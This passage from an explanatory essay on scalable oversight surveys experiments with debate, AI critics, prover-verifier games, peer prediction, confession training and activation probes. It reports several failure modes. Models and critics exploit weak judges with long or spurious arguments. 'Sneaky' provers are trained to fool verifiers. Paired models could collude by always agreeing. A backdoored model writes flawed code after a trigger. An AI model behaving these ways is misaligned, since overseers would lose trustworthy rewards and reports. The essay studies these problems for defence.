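A later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. It paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic clearly improved the verdicts in three pairings, mainly because the judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a correct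 answer, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and no people took part. But a tired rater could easily make the same mistake of treating a critique as a substitute for checking.

### Two debaters or one adviser

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner, which earns the reward. The method favours truth if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

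On the planet question, the debater arguing for Venus can say that Venus comes within about 40 million kilometres of Earth. The debater arguing for Mercury can reply that Venus also spends long periods on the far side of the Sun. A judge can confirm this with a quick sketch of the orbits, and then has a reason to doubt an answer that had sounded obvious.

The first clear success with people used human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story that the judge couldn't see, argued for opposing answers to a question about it, and supported their claims with short quotations that the software verified. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who had to argue for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. The next year,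 Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. These were the judges' accuracies:

| Year | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
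| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 did poorly as a debater in 2023, partly because it repeated quotations and seldom answered its opponent. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human advisers argued for a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

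Khan and colleagues then used best-of-N selection to make the models more persuasive, with another model choosing the most convincing of up to 16 versions of each argument. In debates, this made judges *more* accurate, because debaters arguing for the right answer gained more from the selection than their opponents did. With a lone adviser, it made judges *less* accurate, because advisers arguing for the wrong answer gained more. The reason for part of this is simple arithmetic. If an adviser argues for each answer half of the time, then

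judge's accuracy = ½ × (share convinced when the adviser is right + share unconvinced when the adviser is wrong)

An adviser who always convinced the judge would bring accuracy down to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

Ordinary rating is more like consulting the lone adviser than judging a debate. Michael and colleagues designed the adviser as a worst-case version of RLHF, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the adviser setup to a user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. A rater comparing two answers sees an alternative, but neither answer responds to the other, and both may contain the same mistake. So the finding that persuasive debaters help judges is no reason to expect persuasive answers to help raters.

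The comparison is harsh on RLHF in one respect, because a commercial model doesn't argue for the wrong answer half of the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. The AI judges were just as likely to believe it when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. A reward based on their verdicts would have given right answers no advantage over wrong ones, as the strong claim about plausibility predicts. When an opponent could reply, judges were slightly less likely to accept right answers but much more likely to reject wrong ones.

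In all nine tasks in that 2024 study, judges did better with debate than with the adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer. Compared with judges working alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, though not as much as letting the judge read the article. It gave little or no advantage in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Much of the success in the story experiments may therefore have come from the debaters finding the right passages. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. The judge still has to decide whose evidence is better, which is easier than answering alone mainly when the evidence is short and genuine.

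### When neither side can find the flaw

A debate about a long argument can't cover every step. In recursive debate, one debater breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. A dispute over a large change to a program might come down to which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the program.

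A dishonest debater can defeat this by splitting an easy question into claims that are too hard to check. The honest debater may know there is a flaw somewhere but lose because they cannot find it. This problem, called obfuscated arguments, had already arisen in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. One debater, Alice, breaks her argument into claims. The other, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a probability and show that it is too high or too low. If neither of them can tell where the flaw is, Alice can't show that any of Bob's probabilities are wrong, and she loses. The researchers proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a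 dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has.

This protection also makes some correct arguments lose. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps, all of them true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. Each estimate looks reasonable, but together they give the conclusion a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when these probabilities change slightly. A program backed by many overlapping tests might qualify.

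An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it. The result assumes that people judge the small claims reliably. Each one should be far easier to judge than the whole argument, but a misconception shared by all the judges would still be a problem.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinions about the stories, whereas real raters often have opinions about what they are judging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that people may defer too readily to an AI system they think knows more than they do.

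*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate could change mistaken beliefs. The five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. After a debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

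The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with the adviser is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would probably have risen somewhat even if everyone had guessed again at random. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the adviser group had 80, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found, so a model trained on these verdicts would receive a very noisy reward.

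Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards didn't help. Among AI judges that hadn't been assigned prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant.

### Training models by debate

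All of these experiments used models that had already been trained. Kenton and colleagues also used debate during training, in the 2026 mathematics experiment where a model learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticized it. The writer's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went to the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

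With the critic, accuracy on new problems reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without it accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also remained informative for much longer. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Critiques had to be limited in length. In early runs without a limit, they became much longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but sometimes prevented the critic from explaining itself. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate would probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. The contest therefore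 leaves the judge's weakness for certain cues in place and gives the critic a reason to exploit it too. It is unknown whether human judges could resist such exploitation under this kind of training.

### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers whose errors are easier to see, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with a game between "provers" and a small verifier, using school maths problems. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat the process, so each round exposes the verifier to more convincing errors.

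People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and worse at checking the misleading prover's. The improvement suggests that reasoning written for a weak AI checker can also be clearer to people.

Training only for correct answers produced a more accurate model than training for clarity, but its solutions were harder to follow. A developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for answers that people can check, and the best choice may differ between a medical question and a puzzle. As Elasky and colleagues note, training for clarity aims for legible reasoning, not true conclusions as such. It also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, and raters still need some knowledge of the subject to follow even the clearer solutions.

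### Relying less on a judge

Peer prediction, a method that economists developed for collecting honest reviews, rewards a report for helping to predict what someone else will report. Suppose two models investigate a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely, and each independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. If one concludes "yes", the chance that the other does too is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The scorer therefore turns a report of "yes" into a 68% forecast that the other model will say "yes", and gives it

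score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the other model says "yes" and 0 if it says "no". If the other model is honest, reporting "yes" truthfully earns 0.78 on average, while switching to "no" earns 0.65. No person has to know the answer.

But if both models always say "yes", each earns 0.90. They would earn the same by always reporting what a typical rater believes, because they would always agree. Peer prediction can therefore reward two human simulators even more than two honest models. People no longer have to judge each answer, but they have to judge whether the models' errors are independent and whether the models have settled on an uninformative way of agreeing. This may be hard when both models have learned from much the same text.

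Another approach is to ask a model to report its own mistakes and to reward that report separately, so that admitting an invented citation doesn't lower the reward for the original answer. If it did, training would discourage the admission. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to write such reports, called "confessions". When its main answer contained a lie or an omission, the model often admitted it, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

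Somebody still has to decide whether a confession is accurate. An admission is fairly easy to check because the checker knows where to look, but a report of "no errors" is as hard to check as the answer itself. The method also can't reveal a mistake that the model doesn't recognize, such as naming Venus as the closest planet because that is what it learned.

Developers can also try to read the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern associated with some property. Researchers at Anthropic built one from only two examples, one in which an AI model says it is helpful and one in which it says it isn't. They took the difference in internal activity between the two and looked for it in new outputs. On a model trained to write flawed code after a trigger, the probe gave a bad program a higher score than a good one 99.3% of the time.

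Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the programming model from their study of unintended misleading. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but it did little better than chance. The sabotaged model had learned a distinct behaviour that the trigger switched on, which probably left a clear internal signal. The programming model had learned to write programs that passed easy tests, and there may have been no internal sign of a wrong program for any probe to detect. The result could also mean that this probe missed information that was there, since a classifier did recover the unstated truth in one version of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles.

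Labelling a probe's training examples can be much easier than judging a difficult answer, and labelling two examples takes almost no work. It is harder to know whether the probe still works on answers people can't check. If it learned from people's labels, it may track the model's representation of what people would believe, which is the human simulator again. Rewarding a model for satisfying the probe would also push the model to exploit any mistakes the probe makes.
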